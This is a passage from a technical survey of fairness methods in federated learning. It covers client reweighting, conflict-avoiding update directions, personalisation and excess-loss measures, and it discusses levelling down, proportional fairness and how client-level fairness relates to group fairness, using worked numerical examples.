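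However, clients can have similar gradients and still have different losses. In the example with ten clients, the gradients are 2w and 2(w − 1), which differ by 2 at every w. The penalty is constant, so FairGrad stays at w = 0.1 and leaves the tenth client with a loss of 0.81. FairGrad can also widen the gap between clients' losses. For two clients with losses w² and 4(w − 1)², FedAvg settles at w = 0.8, where the losses are 0.64 and 0.16. With γ = 0.1, FairGrad moves to w = 0.88, where they are 0.78 and 0.06, because the penalty pulls the model towards the client whose gradient changes faster.

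In 11 of 12 settings in Kharaghani and colleagues' image experiments, FairGrad or its exact variant had the lowest or joint lowest variance in accuracy. This is evidence for the method on those datasets, but the theory does not explain it because the loss functions of neural networks are not parabolas.

FairGrad also needs more computation and communication per round, because the penalty's gradient involves second derivatives of the loss and each client has to send the server its gradient as well as its model. In one variant, clients avoid an extra exchange by comparing their gradient with the previous round's average. In the exact variant, they wait for the current average. Kharaghani and colleagues tested both with every client taking part in every round, which isn't possible in a federation of phones.

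### How the objectives relate to one another

With clients that count equally, q-FFL at q = 1 minimises half the mean of the squared losses, which is half the variance plus half the square of the mean loss, so it contains a variance penalty. Its weight for client k, F_k, divided by the mean loss f, is

F_k / f = 1 + (F_k − f)/f,

which is the variance penalty's weight with λ = 1/(2f). For the losses 0.2, 0.4 and 1.8, λ is 0.625 and the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 2.25. Since losses are never negative, this λ never exceeds the limit beyond which weights turn negative. At each step of training, q-FFL at q = 1 is thus a variance penalty whose strength adjusts itself to a safe value.

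Kharaghani and colleagues prove a looser link for clients whose data all come from the same source. If no client's expected loss exceeds C, the expected q-FFL objective at q = 1 is at most C times the expected variance-penalised objective at a matching penalty strength. The bound compares the values of the two objectives but does not show that the two objectives lead to similar models.

They also ask when the choice of objective makes no difference. If all clients have the same loss or the same gradient at FedAvg's solution, that solution is also a stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) of the variance penalty and of q-FFL. Their theorem states the same for FairGrad, but equal losses are not enough in that case. Adding 0.48 to the second client's loss in the example above makes both losses 0.64 at w = 0.8, yet FairGrad still moves to 0.88, because adding a constant to a loss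 does not change its gradient.

Conversely, the variance penalty does move the solution when, for instance, one client has a nonzero gradient and a loss that differs from the value all the others share, as the tenth client does in the running example.

### Treating each client's loss as its own objective

Another family of methods keeps the clients' losses separate and changes how the server combines their updates. Let g_k be client k's update, which points along its gradient, and let the server move the model from w to w − ηd. For a small step, client k's loss falls by about η times the inner product of ∇F_k and d. If the inner product of g_k and d is negative, the step probably raises client k's loss. This is called a *conflict*.

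Suppose client A holds 80% of the data and its update is (1, 0), while client B holds 20% and its update is (−0.6, 0.8). FedAvg's direction is 0.8 times A's update plus 0.2 times B's, or (0.68, 0.16). Its inner product is 0.68 with A's update and −0.28 with B's, so the step helps A and harms B.

FedMGDA+, the method by Hu and colleagues that resists exaggerated losses, looks for a direction that helps every client. It takes the shortest of all weighted averages of the clients' updates with nonnegative weights. In the example, this is the midpoint, (0.2, 0.4), and its inner product with each update is 0.2. The shortest average never conflicts with any client, because if it did, shifting a little weight to that client's update would make it shorter.

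When the shortest average has length zero, no direction lowers every client's loss, and training stops at a point called *Pareto stationary*. In the example with ten clients, every w from 0 to 1 is Pareto stationary, so the result depends on where training starts. From w = 2, the model moves down to 1 and stops, leaving nine clients with a loss of 1 and the tenth with 0. From w = −1, it stops at 0, leaving the tenth client with a loss of 1. Training can therefore end with very uneven losses even if no client's loss rises along the way. FedMGDA+ can also limit how far the weights differ from FedAvg's, which weakens the guarantee but gives a solution closer to the average.

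FedFV works through the clients' updates in pairs, and when two conflict, it subtracts from each the part that points against the other. A's update becomes (0.64, 0.48) and B's becomes (0, 0.8), each at right angles to the other client's original update, so any average of the two new vectors helps both clients. With more clients, removing one conflict can create another, so the order matters and some conflicts may remain. *FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026) describes FedLF as adding unevenness as a further objective and working layer by layer through the network. The extra objective changes the path training takes, but if the method still takes the shortest average, it stops wherever the clients' own updates already cancel.

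### Correcting the average as little as possible

Two methods from 2026 start with a preferred direction for the server's update and change it only as much as the clients' updates require.

*CRAFT* (Wang, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) scales every client's update to length one, then chooses a server direction whose inner product with each scaled update equals a positive target, the client's share of the participating clients' data. With A and B, the targets are 0.8 and 0.2, and the only direction that meets them is (0.8, 0.85). A neural network has far more parameters than there are clients in a round, so many directions usually meet the targets. CRAFT takes the one closest to the previous round's update, which it computes directly from a formula. It does this separately for each layer, so a conflict in one layer does not distort the others.

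CRAFT cannot always meet its targets, for instance when two clients' updates point in exactly opposite directions. It then gets as close to them as possible. Wang, Liu and Thuerey argue that such exact dependence between updates is very unlikely in a large network. The targets set very little progress for a client with 0.1% of the data, though never a negative amount.

FedPCD starts from the current round's FedAvg update and sets a minimum for each client instead of an exact target. In each round:

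1. The server averages the updates as FedAvg does. It scales the average to length one, giving g_0, and does the same to each client's update, giving g_k.
2. It finds the direction d that minimises ½‖d − g_0‖² while the inner product of g_k and d is at least τ for every client k.
3. It rescales d to the length of the original average and moves the model.

Here τ is a small positive number, between 0.005 and 0.1 in Irshaid and colleagues' experiments. If FedAvg's direction already gives every client the required minimum progress, FedPCD uses it unchanged. Otherwise, d equals g_0 plus positive multiples of the updates from the clients whose progress along d is exactly that minimum.

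In the example, g_0 is (0.97, 0.23), and its inner product with B's update is −0.40. With τ = 0.1, the server adds 0.50 times B's update, which gives d = (0.67, 0.63). A's requirement is met without a correction, so the server adds no more of A's update. The next table compares the methods for steps of equal length. It lists the inner product of each method's direction, scaled to length one, with each client's update. FedMGDA+ appears without its limit on the weights.

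| | Progress for A | Progress for B |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.97 | −0.40 |
| FedMGDA+ | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| CRAFT | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| FedPCD, τ = 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |

FedMGDA+ treats the two clients alike, although A holds four times as much data as B. CRAFT and FedPCD keep most of A's progress and make B's progress positive.

Minimums are easier to satisfy than exact targets. Irshaid and colleagues prove that if some direction meets a set of targets exactly, the closest direction that meets or exceeds them is no further from the starting direction than the closest exact one. Some targets can be met as minimums but not exactly. With three clients whose updates are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the direction (τ, τ) gives each at least τ, but no direction gives all three exactly τ for τ > 0. The proof compares the two kinds of constraint from the same starting direction, whereas CRAFT and FedPCD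 start from different ones.

When only some clients take part in a round, these constraints protect only those clients. FedPCD therefore stores the latest update from every client seen in the last H rounds and imposes the same minimum for them. With 100 clients, 10 taking part per round and H = 10, the constraints cover about 69 clients on average. The stored updates seem to matter more than the minimum. On CIFAR-10 with the strongest skew, removing them cut mean accuracy from 74.8% to 59.3%, close to FedAvg's 57.5%, while setting τ to zero lowered it by only half a point.

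These methods require the server to compare individual clients' updates, so they do not work with cryptography that reveals only totals, such as the kind Ro and colleagues used for the Spanish keyboard. They also protect a hostile client's progress as much as an honest client's.

### What FedPCD's convergence theorem assumes

Irshaid and colleagues prove that over T rounds, the average squared length of the gradient of the mean loss is at most a constant divided by T. In other words, training approaches a stationary point of FedAvg's own objective. The theorem assumes that:

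- every client takes part in every round, takes the same number of local steps and computes each gradient on all its data, and the server keeps no history;
- each client's gradient changes at a limited rate, the mean loss has a lower bound, and the step sizes are small enough;
- in every round some direction satisfies all the minimums, and the cosine of the angle between the chosen direction and each client's update is at least some fixed γ > 0.

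The experiments did not meet the conditions on participation and history, since only 5% or 10% of clients took part in each round and the memory covered ten rounds. The condition on the angle is the most restrictive. It must hold with the same γ throughout training, but a positive τ guarantees only that the cosine is positive in each round. The cosine could still shrink towards zero.

From the same assumptions, Irshaid and colleagues derive that every client's gradient goes to zero. If the losses are convex and training converges to a model, that model would then be the best possible one for every client. No such model exists when clients give the same input different labels, as the two clients in Mohri and colleagues' proof do. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where a shared model has to favour some clients over others, and Irshaid and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply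 to arbitrary differences between clients.

Even where the theorem holds, it does not guarantee that every client's loss falls in every round. A step of fixed size is guaranteed to lower client k's loss only if it is small compared with the ratio of the client's own gradient to the server's update. A client whose loss is already near its minimum has a very small gradient, so it is the easiest to harm by overshooting. "Protection" here means only that the update direction initially lowers each client's loss, with no guarantee about the client's accuracy.

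### Giving each client its own model

All these methods look for one set of parameters that suits everyone. Ditto gives up that requirement. The clients train a shared model as usual, and each client also trains a personal model, v_k, which it keeps. Wang, Liu and Thuerey describe the tie between the two as a proximal term, a penalty on the distance from the shared model. Client k minimises

F_k(v_k) + (λ/2) ‖v_k − w‖²,

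where w is the shared model. The parameter λ, as Kasthuri Arachchige, Boeva and Abghari (2025), in *FEDABOOST*, put it, controls how close the two models stay. At λ = 0 the client trains alone, and as λ grows its personal model approaches the shared one.

In the example with ten clients, FedAvg's shared model is w = 0.1. With λ = 2, the tenth client's personal model is 0.55 and its loss falls from 0.81 to 0.20. The other nine clients each get a personal model of 0.05, and their loss falls from 0.01 to 0.0025. No change to the shared model could reduce every client's loss, because moving it towards the tenth client moves it away from the other nine.

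Any client that finds the best v_k has a training loss no higher than the shared model gives it, because the shared model is a candidate for v_k with a distance penalty of zero. The client may still do worse on new data if it has few examples and overfits them, and the pull towards the shared model is meant to limit this. The best λ therefore depends on how much data a client has and how unusual that data is. Personal models do not help a client that cannot train, such as a hospital that has patients but no labelled records.

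Ditto can be combined with methods that improve the shared model. When Wang, Liu and Thuerey replaced Ditto's averaging step with CRAFT, mean accuracy rose.

Ditto produces a shared model and a personal model for each client, so comparisons that include it depend on which kind was scored. In Irshaid and colleagues' tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Ditto's mean accuracy, spread and worst-10% accuracy are identical to FedAvg's in every setting. This would happen if they had scored only the shared model, which Ditto trains by ordinary averaging.

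## When equal accuracy is not in the clients' interest

Variance falls when accuracy rises for badly served clients or drops for well-served ones. To see how far this can go, we can add to the earlier four-client example a third model, C, that is 50% accurate for every client.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 95 | 82 | 50 |
| Client 2 | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| Client 3 | 85 | 78 | 50 |
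| Client 4 | 50 | 72 | 50 |
| Mean | 80 | 78 | 50 |
| Variance | 312.5 | 14 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the worst client | 50 | 72 | 50 |
| Product of the four accuracies, in millions | 36.3 | 36.8 | 6.25 |

C has the best possible variance and Jain's index, but no client does better under C than under A, and three do much worse. Philosophers call a change like the one from A to C levelling down, because it makes outcomes more equal by making those who do well worse off, with little or no gain to those who do badly.

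A training method can make accuracy more equal across clients while performing poorly overall. Irshaid and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-100 in six set-ups. The agnostic objective, which minimises the largest client loss, gave the smallest standard deviation of client accuracy in all six. But its overall accuracy ranged from 5.6% to 14.6%, while the best accuracies ranged from 18.3% to 36.5%, and accuracy that low has little room to vary between clients.

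### Equality and priority

In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Anyone who holds this view must accept that removing an inequality is in one way an improvement, even if it harms some people and helps nobody. If some people are blind, for example, blinding everyone else would be in one way better. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection.

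On what Parfit called the Priority View, benefits matter more the worse off the people who receive them are. Only how well off people are in absolute terms counts, not how they compare with others. Parfit compared the worse-off to people at high altitudes, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. On this view, a loss to the better-off that helps nobody makes things worse and in no way better.

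Variance fits the first view because it depends only on the differences between clients. An objective fits the Priority View if lowering any client's loss improves it, and lowering a high loss improves it more. q-FFL meets this condition when q is above zero, but the variance penalty does not, because it can give a well-served client a negative weight.

Parfit thought the objection strong but not decisive. Most egalitarians care about total benefit as well as equality, so they can say that C is better than A in one respect but much worse overall. Parfit (2012) later argued that this reply does not save their view, because a theory is implausible if it makes implausible claims about which facts can make an outcome better. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin argues that egalitarians can resist the objection. One of his arguments, as Parfit reports it, is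 that it would be bad if mass murderers fared better than saints, even if this were bad for no one.

The case for valuing equality in itself is weakest when the clients in a federation have nothing to do with each other. Phone owners rarely know how well a keyboard works on other people's phones, so a gap in accuracy between them has no effects of its own. A gap between competing banks can have such effects, because a better fraud detector at one bank may push fraud towards the others.

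### Levelling down in other machine learning

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe the same problem in methods for group fairness. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers can catch more cases among Black patients by changing their least certain "low risk" predictions to "high risk". At some point, further changes would reduce accuracy too much. The designers could still close the remaining gap by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but this would miss more cancers among white patients without helping Black patients.

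Mittelstadt and colleagues trace this to the way researchers select models. Researchers look for the highest accuracy at a given level of equality, and they lose the least accuracy by changing the least certain predictions in both groups, which raises one group's results and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two widely used fairness toolkits and found this pattern in both. Researchers usually report only the gap between groups, so readers can't see that one group's results got worse.

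Their objection covers only losses that do not help the worse-off group. Choosing C over A is therefore levelling down, but choosing B over A is not if client 4's 22-point gain requires the losses of clients 1, 2 and 3.

One proposal is to set a minimum that every group must reach. Applied to clients, a minimum of 70% would admit B and exclude A and C. But someone has to choose the minimum, and no model can reach it for a client whose data are too hard. Li and colleagues also point out a practical difficulty, which is that one constraint per device could mean millions of constraints.

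### The worst-off rule and the product of accuracies

The worst-off rule ranks models by the accuracy of the worst-served client. It puts B first and ranks A and C equal, although three clients do far better under A than under C. Breaking ties by the accuracy of the next-worst client, and so on upwards, would put A above C.

The best-known version of the rule is John Rawls's difference principle, which Parfit reads as an extreme form of the Priority View. Rawls applied it to the basic structure of society, alongside principles of equal liberty and opportunity, so it does not by itself justify minimising the largest loss in a federation. The rule's drawback is that a one-point gain for the worst-served client outweighs any loss to the others.

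Comparing the models by the product of the clients' accuracies is a compromise. B's product is slightly higher than A's, and C's is far lower than either. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so an extra point for a client with accuracy a is worth about 1/a. Under model A, a point for client 4 counts 1.9 times as much as a point for client 1. Maximising the product is called proportional fairness, which is alpha-fairness with α = 1.

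Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning*, adapted this rule to training. They could not simply put losses in place of utilities, as q-FFL does, because minimising the product of losses rewards unevenness. Losses of 1/3 and 2/3 have a product of 2/9, which is lower than the 1/4 for two losses of 1/2. They define client k's utility as M − F_k instead, where M is a constant, and minimise

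−[p_1 log(M − F_1(w)) + … + p_m log(M − F_m(w))].

Client k's weight during training is then p_k / (M − F_k). For three clients with equal p_k and losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.8, scaling the weights to average 1 gives:

| | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.4 | Loss 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 2 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 2.43 |
| M = 5 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.27 |

M therefore controls how strongly training favours badly served clients, and it has to be set by hand. The formula also fails if a loss exceeds M, so Zhang and colleagues modify it for losses close to M.

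Using accuracies still requires such a choice. If a task has two equally common classes, guessing is right half the time, so it may make sense to count only accuracy above 50%. A's product is then zero because client 4 does no better than guessing, while B's is much higher.

A result is proportionally fair if no available alternative would give the clients a positive average percentage change in utility. Such a result may not exist. Moving from A to B changes the four accuracies by −14%, −11%, −8% and +44%, an average of +2.7%. Moving back changes them by +16%, +13%, +9% and −31%, an average of +1.7%. If A and B were the only options, neither would be proportionally fair. Zhang and colleagues point out that this can happen when the set of achievable utilities is not convex, meaning that a point between two achievable results may not be achievable. A result with the highest product of utilities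 usually still exists, so they aim for that.

### Clients whose data are unequally hard

Parfit's argument assumes that each extra unit is an equal benefit, whoever gets it. These rules, like alpha-fairness, treat accuracy or loss that way, even if some clients' data are harder to predict. Suppose label errors prevent any model from exceeding 80% accuracy on one client's data, while the limit for a second client is 95%. Equal accuracy is possible only at 80% or below, so the second client gives up at least 15 points and the first gains nothing.

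The same holds for losses. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, show that if all clients have the same loss, it cannot be lower than the best loss achievable for the client with the hardest data, because that client has the same loss too.

*FOCUS* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of hospitals that train a model together. Some have high-resolution images with detailed labels, which are expensive to collect, and others have low-resolution images with noisy labels. Forcing similar accuracy on all the hospitals would penalise those with good data and might discourage them from taking part.

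Chu and colleagues instead compare clients by excess loss, which is a client's loss minus the lowest loss any model could reach on its data. They measure unfairness as the largest difference in excess loss between any two clients.

In the two-client proof by Mohri and colleagues, one client's label is always 1 and the other's is random, so their lowest possible losses are 0 and 0.69. The next table compares three models that assign different probabilities to label 1.

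| Probability of label 1 | Loss, predictable client | Loss, random client | Excess loss, predictable client | Excess loss, random client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (agnostic) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 (pooled data) | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 (equal excess loss) | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The agnostic model is perfectly fair when measured by loss but the least fair of the three when measured by excess loss, because it does no better than guessing for the predictable client. Equalising excess loss moves the model in the opposite direction, past the pooled-data model, and gives the random client the highest loss in the table.

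FOCUS, proposed by Chu and colleagues, trains several models instead of one. The server sends all of them to every client. Each client measures its loss under each model and updates the probability that it belongs with that model, multiplying the old probability by e^(−loss) and rescaling. If a client starts at 50% for each of two models and has losses of 0.3 and 0.8, its probabilities become 62% and 38%, and after a second round with the same losses, 73% and 27%. The client then trains each model, and the server averages the clients' versions of each one, weighting each client by its probability for that model. To make a prediction, a client averages the models' outputs, weighted by its own probabilities.

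Chu and colleagues prove that this gives a smaller difference in excess loss between clients than FedAvg for linear models and other convex losses. For linear models, they assume that clients fall into well-separated groups and that training starts close to the right grouping. Erraji and colleagues consider the assumptions very strong. Clients also have to download and train several models in each round.

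### Why excess loss is hard to estimate

Nobody can observe the lowest loss that a model could reach on a client's data. In EAGLE, Erraji and colleagues' method, each client estimates it by training the best model it can on one part of its data and measuring the loss on the other. A client with few examples will usually train a poor model and overestimate its lowest loss. Its excess loss then looks smaller than it is, and EAGLE gives the client less weight than it should. A dishonest client could gain weight by reporting a falsely low estimate. Erraji and colleagues acknowledge that EAGLE depends on reliable estimates and on clients that are always available, which limits its use on phones.

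EAGLE adds λ times the variance of the excess losses to the mean loss. This penalty can again cause levelling down. In one experiment, five simulated clients held images of handwritten digits, each with a different share of ambiguous images. The benchmark was the loss each client reached by training alone, so a negative excess loss means the client did better with the shared model.

| | Client that gained most | Client that gained least | Variance of the excess losses | Accuracy |
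|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −0.88 | −0.08 | 0.081 | 88.9% |
| EAGLE, λ = 0.3 | −0.90 | −0.10 | 0.086 | 89.7% |
| EAGLE, λ = 5 | +0.25 | +0.43 | 0.006 | 81.4% |

At λ = 5 the variance almost disappeared, but every client did worse than it would have done alone. At λ = 0.3 accuracy and the result for the client that gained least were both slightly better than under FedAvg, but the variance was no lower. For some of the figures, the small differences between the first two rows are within the variation between runs.

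*Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), by Carey and Wu, compares each client's loss with its best loss as a ratio rather than a difference. If two clients' best losses are 0.1 and 0.6, equal differences would allow losses of 0.2 and 0.7, while equal ratios would allow 0.2 and 1.2. Equal ratios may therefore let the client with harder data fall much further behind.

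All versions of excess loss take the quality of a client's data as given, although poor data can itself result from unfairness. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention pulse oximeters that overestimated blood oxygen in minority patients, which delayed their treatment. If a hospital's records contain many such readings, a model may predict badly for its patients and still have a low excess loss.

### Whether a client is better off taking part

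Suppose the four clients in the first example would reach accuracies of 93%, 88%, 70% and 45% by training alone. A client's gain from federating is its accuracy with the federated model minus its accuracy alone.

| | Accuracy alone | Gain under A | Gain under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 93 | +2 | −11 |
| Client 2 | 88 | +2 | −8 |
| Client 3 | 70 | +15 | +8 |
| Client 4 | 45 | +5 | +27 |

Every client does better under A than it would alone, but clients 1 and 2 do worse under B. B still scores better than A on variance, the worst-off rule and the product, because none of these takes account of how well clients could do alone. If clients 1 and 2 leave, the other two lose the benefit of their data, so B may hurt client 4, the client it was meant to help.

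Clients can limit their losses by keeping their own models. If each client uses the better of its two models, B gives accuracies of 93%, 88%, 78% and 72%. The mean is then 82.75%, higher than A's 80%, and the lowest accuracy is still 72%. But clients 1 and 2 would contribute data and computing time without benefiting.

Differences in the amount of data are enough to create this conflict. Suppose two clients each want to estimate the average of some quantity in their own population. One has 5 measurements and the other has 25. The variance of each measurement is 10, and the expected squared difference between the two true averages is 2. The expected squared errors are then:

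| | Client with 5 measurements | Client with 25 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Average of all 30 measurements | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| Equal weight to each client's average | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Pooling all the measurements helps both clients but leaves a large gap between their errors. Equalising their errors would nearly triple the larger client's error compared with working alone, so that client would do better to leave.

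Donahue and Kleinberg consider two standards of fairness for such cases. One limits how much the clients' errors may differ, and the other rewards clients for contributing more data. In the example, the larger client has five times as much data, and under pooling the smaller client's error is 4.4 times as large. The errors are close to inversely proportional to the amount of data, but the gap between them would exceed any tight limit.

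Cho and colleagues build clients' willingness to join into the training objective, maximising the number of clients for whom the shared model is good enough to be worth using. If "good enough" means better than training alone, A scores 4 and B scores 2. This count changes only in jumps, so training needs a smooth substitute, such as an S-shaped curve for each client that rises steeply around the point where the client becomes willing. Each client's weight is the slope of its curve, so clients close to that point get the most weight, and a client served too badly to become willing gets almost none. The count also treats a gain of one point the same as a gain of 30.

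### Models that no group of clients would reject

A further criterion comes from cooperative game theory, which studies when groups do better by breaking away. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues applied it in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (2022). Let u_i(w) be client i's utility under model w, for instance its accuracy, and let N be the number of clients. As the survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) defines it, a model w is in the *core* if, for every group S of clients and every other model w′, at least one member of S has

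(|S|/N) × u_i(w′) ≤ u_i(w),

where |S| is the number of clients in the group. A group can thus reject a model only if some alternative is better for all its members even after scaling down their utility to match the group's share of the federation. For a group of one, this guarantees each client at least 1/N of its best possible utility. Multiplying one client's utility by a constant does not change the core, because both sides of the inequality change equally. The survey regards this as protection against clients with low-quality data.

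Model C is not in the core, because clients 1, 2 and 3 would get 95, 90 and 85 under A, and three quarters of each figure is still above 50. A and B are both in the core unless some model is better for all four clients at once. A group of three can reach a scaled accuracy of at most 75%, but every such group contains a client that already has at least 78% under either model. Smaller groups can reach at most 50%.

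B is therefore in the core, although clients 1 and 2 would do better alone. Scaling down makes sense when a group that leaves takes only its share of a common budget, but a client that leaves a federation keeps the full accuracy of its own model.

Ray Chaudhury and colleagues proved that a model in the core exists if utilities vary continuously with the parameters and every weighted sum of the utilities, with nonnegative weights, has a convex set of optima. Their method, CoreFed, finds one by maximising the product of utilities, and it is efficient when the utilities are concave, as in linear and logistic regression. Neural networks do not meet these conditions. If w* maximises the product, it is proportionally fair, meaning that the ratios u_i(w′)/u_i(w*) add up to at most N for every other model w′. If a group S could reject w* in favour of some w′, each member's ratio would exceed N/|S|,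 so the group's ratios alone would add up to more than N, a contradiction. In tests on three datasets, CoreFed's utility was similar to FedAvg's.

Utilities may be hard to compare between clients. The proportional veto core avoids them by using only each client's ranking of the candidate models. Roughly, a group can veto a share of the models that matches its share of the clients, so one of four clients can rule out the quarter of the models it likes least. Mukhtiar and colleagues describe Rank-Core-Fed, a 2024 method by Chaudhury and colleagues that looks for a model in this core. Because rankings do not show how much a client gains or loses, a client that would lose one point has the same veto as a client that would lose 40.

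### The case for measuring evenness

Li and colleagues introduced their measure, the variance in accuracy across clients, because a high average can hide clients that a model serves badly. It gives a phone with 50 examples the same weight as a phone with 5,000. Measuring each client's gain over training alone, or its excess loss, protects small clients less. A client with little data trains a poor model alone, so almost any shared model gives it a gain, and its estimated excess loss is likely to be too low.

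Evenness is also easy to measure, because each client only has to test the model on its own data and report one number. Li and colleagues note that devices may not divide along lines such as sex or race. Their measure can be computed without knowing these traits, but it can't be used to compare groups of people within a client. Measuring excess loss or the gain from federating requires each client to train a second model, which is impractical if the clients are phones that take part only once and have few examples.

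Li and colleagues wanted accuracy to be even across clients, but they also required the average to stay nearly the same. That condition rules out C, because the average must fall if some clients lose accuracy and none gains. It does not answer the other two objections. A model with 80% accuracy for all four clients would have the same average as A and zero variance, but clients 1 and 2 would do better alone. And if one of the clients had noisy labels, it might be unable to reach 80%.

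Mittelstadt and colleagues accept equality measures as a warning that a system may be harming some groups, but object to using them to choose which model to deploy. Li and colleagues' procedure falls between these two uses because it compares evenness only among models with nearly the same average. It can still allow some levelling down. In a federation of 100 clients with an average accuracy of 80%, the ten best-served clients could each lose eight points without any other client gaining. The average would fall by 0.8 points, which is within the 1% that Li and colleagues allowed in their experiments, and the variance would usually fall too.

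## Equal accuracy between clients and inequality among the people they serve

A client's accuracy is an average over the people whose data it holds, so equal accuracy across clients does not limit how much accuracy varies between people within a client.

Suppose two hospitals use the same model, and it is 90% accurate at both. At the first, it is 90% accurate for every group of patients. At the second, it is 95% accurate for nine tenths of the patients and 45% accurate for the rest, which averages 90% (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45). The difference in accuracy between the hospitals is zero, but the difference between the two groups at the second hospital is 50 points.

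The smaller a group is, the less its accuracy affects the average. If overall accuracy is 90%, a group that makes up half the patients must have an accuracy of at least 80%. The minimum is 50% for a group that makes up a fifth of the patients, and zero for one that makes up a tenth.

### When equality between clients carries over to groups

If each client holds data from only one group, as a phone with a single owner does, equal accuracy across clients means equal accuracy across groups. But the usual objectives only reduce the variation in accuracy between clients, and the variation that remains may be between groups. Suppose accuracy is 85% on half of the phones and 75% on the other half, a standard deviation of 5 points. No group is worse off if both halves contain the same mix of people, but if the lower half consists of all the speakers of one dialect, their accuracy is 10 points lower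 than everyone else's.

When clients serve several groups, whether equal accuracy across clients implies equal accuracy across groups depends on how the mix of groups varies between clients. Suppose a model is equally accurate for women at every hospital, and likewise for men. If women are 50% of the patients at one hospital and 60% at another, the hospitals can have the same accuracy only if the model is as accurate for women as for men. Nearly equal hospital accuracies guarantee much less, because a one-point difference between these hospitals implies a ten-point gap between the sexes. If women make up the same share of patients everywhere, the hospitals' accuracies are equal however large that gap is.

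Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, make a similar assumption, that a group's data look the same at every client, and ask when protecting the worst-served client also protects the worst-served group. The agnostic objective lets an opponent choose the clients' weights λ_k. Group a then has the weight

μ_a = λ_1 s_a1 + … + λ_m s_am,

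where s_ak is the group's share of client k's data. If a group makes up 10% of every client, its weight is 10% whatever the opponent does. If every group has some client that holds only that group, the opponent can put all the weight on any group, and the two objectives have the same solution. They also agree if the worst-case group weights happen to be among those the opponent can reach.

Papadaki and colleagues developed FedMinMax, which weights groups directly, as Ro and colleagues' method for phones does. In each round, every client takes one gradient step on its reweighted data. Papadaki and colleagues proved that this produces the same model as the equivalent training on pooled data.

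They tested both objectives on census data with 40 clients. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The four groups were defined by sex and income, and the table shows each group's cross-entropy loss.

| | Men, lower income | Men, higher income | Women, lower income | Women, higher income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic, every client holds all groups | 0.263 | 0.701 | 0.086 | 1.096 |
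| Agnostic, one group per client | 0.418 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.349 |
| FedMinMax, every client holds all groups | 0.414 | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.347 |

A loss of 1.096 means giving the correct answer a probability of about one in three. When every client had data from all four groups, the agnostic objective barely improved on FedAvg, which left higher-earning women with a loss of 1.121. With one group per client, it matched FedMinMax. When each client had only men or only women, at both income levels, the agnostic objective did not protect higher-earning women, a group defined by both sex and income. Their loss was 1.285, slightly worse than FedAvg's 1.226.

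FedMinMax has the same drawback as any worst-off rule. The loss for lower-earning women, a much larger group, rose from 0.086 to 0.415.

### Fairness inside clients and across the federation

A model has local group fairness if it treats groups alike at each client, and global group fairness if it treats them alike over all clients together. Hamman and Dutta (2023) studied how the two relate in *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, using *statistical parity*, which requires the same rate of positive predictions for each group.

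Suppose two banks of the same size use a shared model to approve loans. Women are 90% of the customers at one bank and 10% at the other. If the model rejects everyone at the first bank and approves everyone at the second, each bank treats its women and men alike, but overall the model approves 90% of men and 10% of women. The reverse can also happen. If both banks have equal numbers of women and men, and the model approves all the men and none of the women at one bank but does the opposite at the other, approval rates for women and men are equal across the federation and as unequal as possible at each bank.

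Hamman and Dutta measure disparity as the information, in bits, that a prediction gives about a person's group. It is zero when approval rates are equal, and it is 0.53 for the federation in the first example. They split disparity into three parts:

- The *unique* part is information about the group that the prediction carries and the client's identity does not.
- The *redundant* part is information that the prediction and the client's identity both carry, as when the model rejects everyone at the bank with mostly female customers.
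- The *masked* part appears only when one knows both the prediction and the client, as when the banks favour opposite sexes.

Global disparity is the sum of the unique and redundant parts, and local disparity is the sum of the unique and masked parts, so removing all local disparity leaves the redundant part, and removing all global disparity leaves the masked part. Local fairness guarantees global fairness if every client has the same mix of groups. The same decomposition holds when clients have personal models.

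Hamman and Dutta split census data between two clients and added a penalty on the gap between women and men to each client's training loss. When both clients had the same mix, local and global disparity fell from 0.036 bits to 0.006. When one client held mostly women and the other mostly men, local disparity rose from 0.001 to 0.011 and global disparity from 0.043 to 0.063. When the clients had opposite relations between sex and income, the penalty nearly halved local disparity, from 0.176 to 0.094, but global disparity rose from 0.032 to 0.042.

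They also computed the highest accuracy any model could reach for a given amount of disparity. In artificial data where each of two clients drew 90% of its records from one group, no model with zero disparity at both levels could exceed 64% accuracy. Real models may do worse, because the calculation uses only counts of groups, clients and labels and doesn't account for how well the inputs predict the label.

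Much of this loss of accuracy comes from statistical parity itself. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the correct answer is positive for 80% of one and 20% of the other. A perfect predictor would violate parity, and any model that gives both groups positive predictions at the same rate would be wrong about at least 30% of people.

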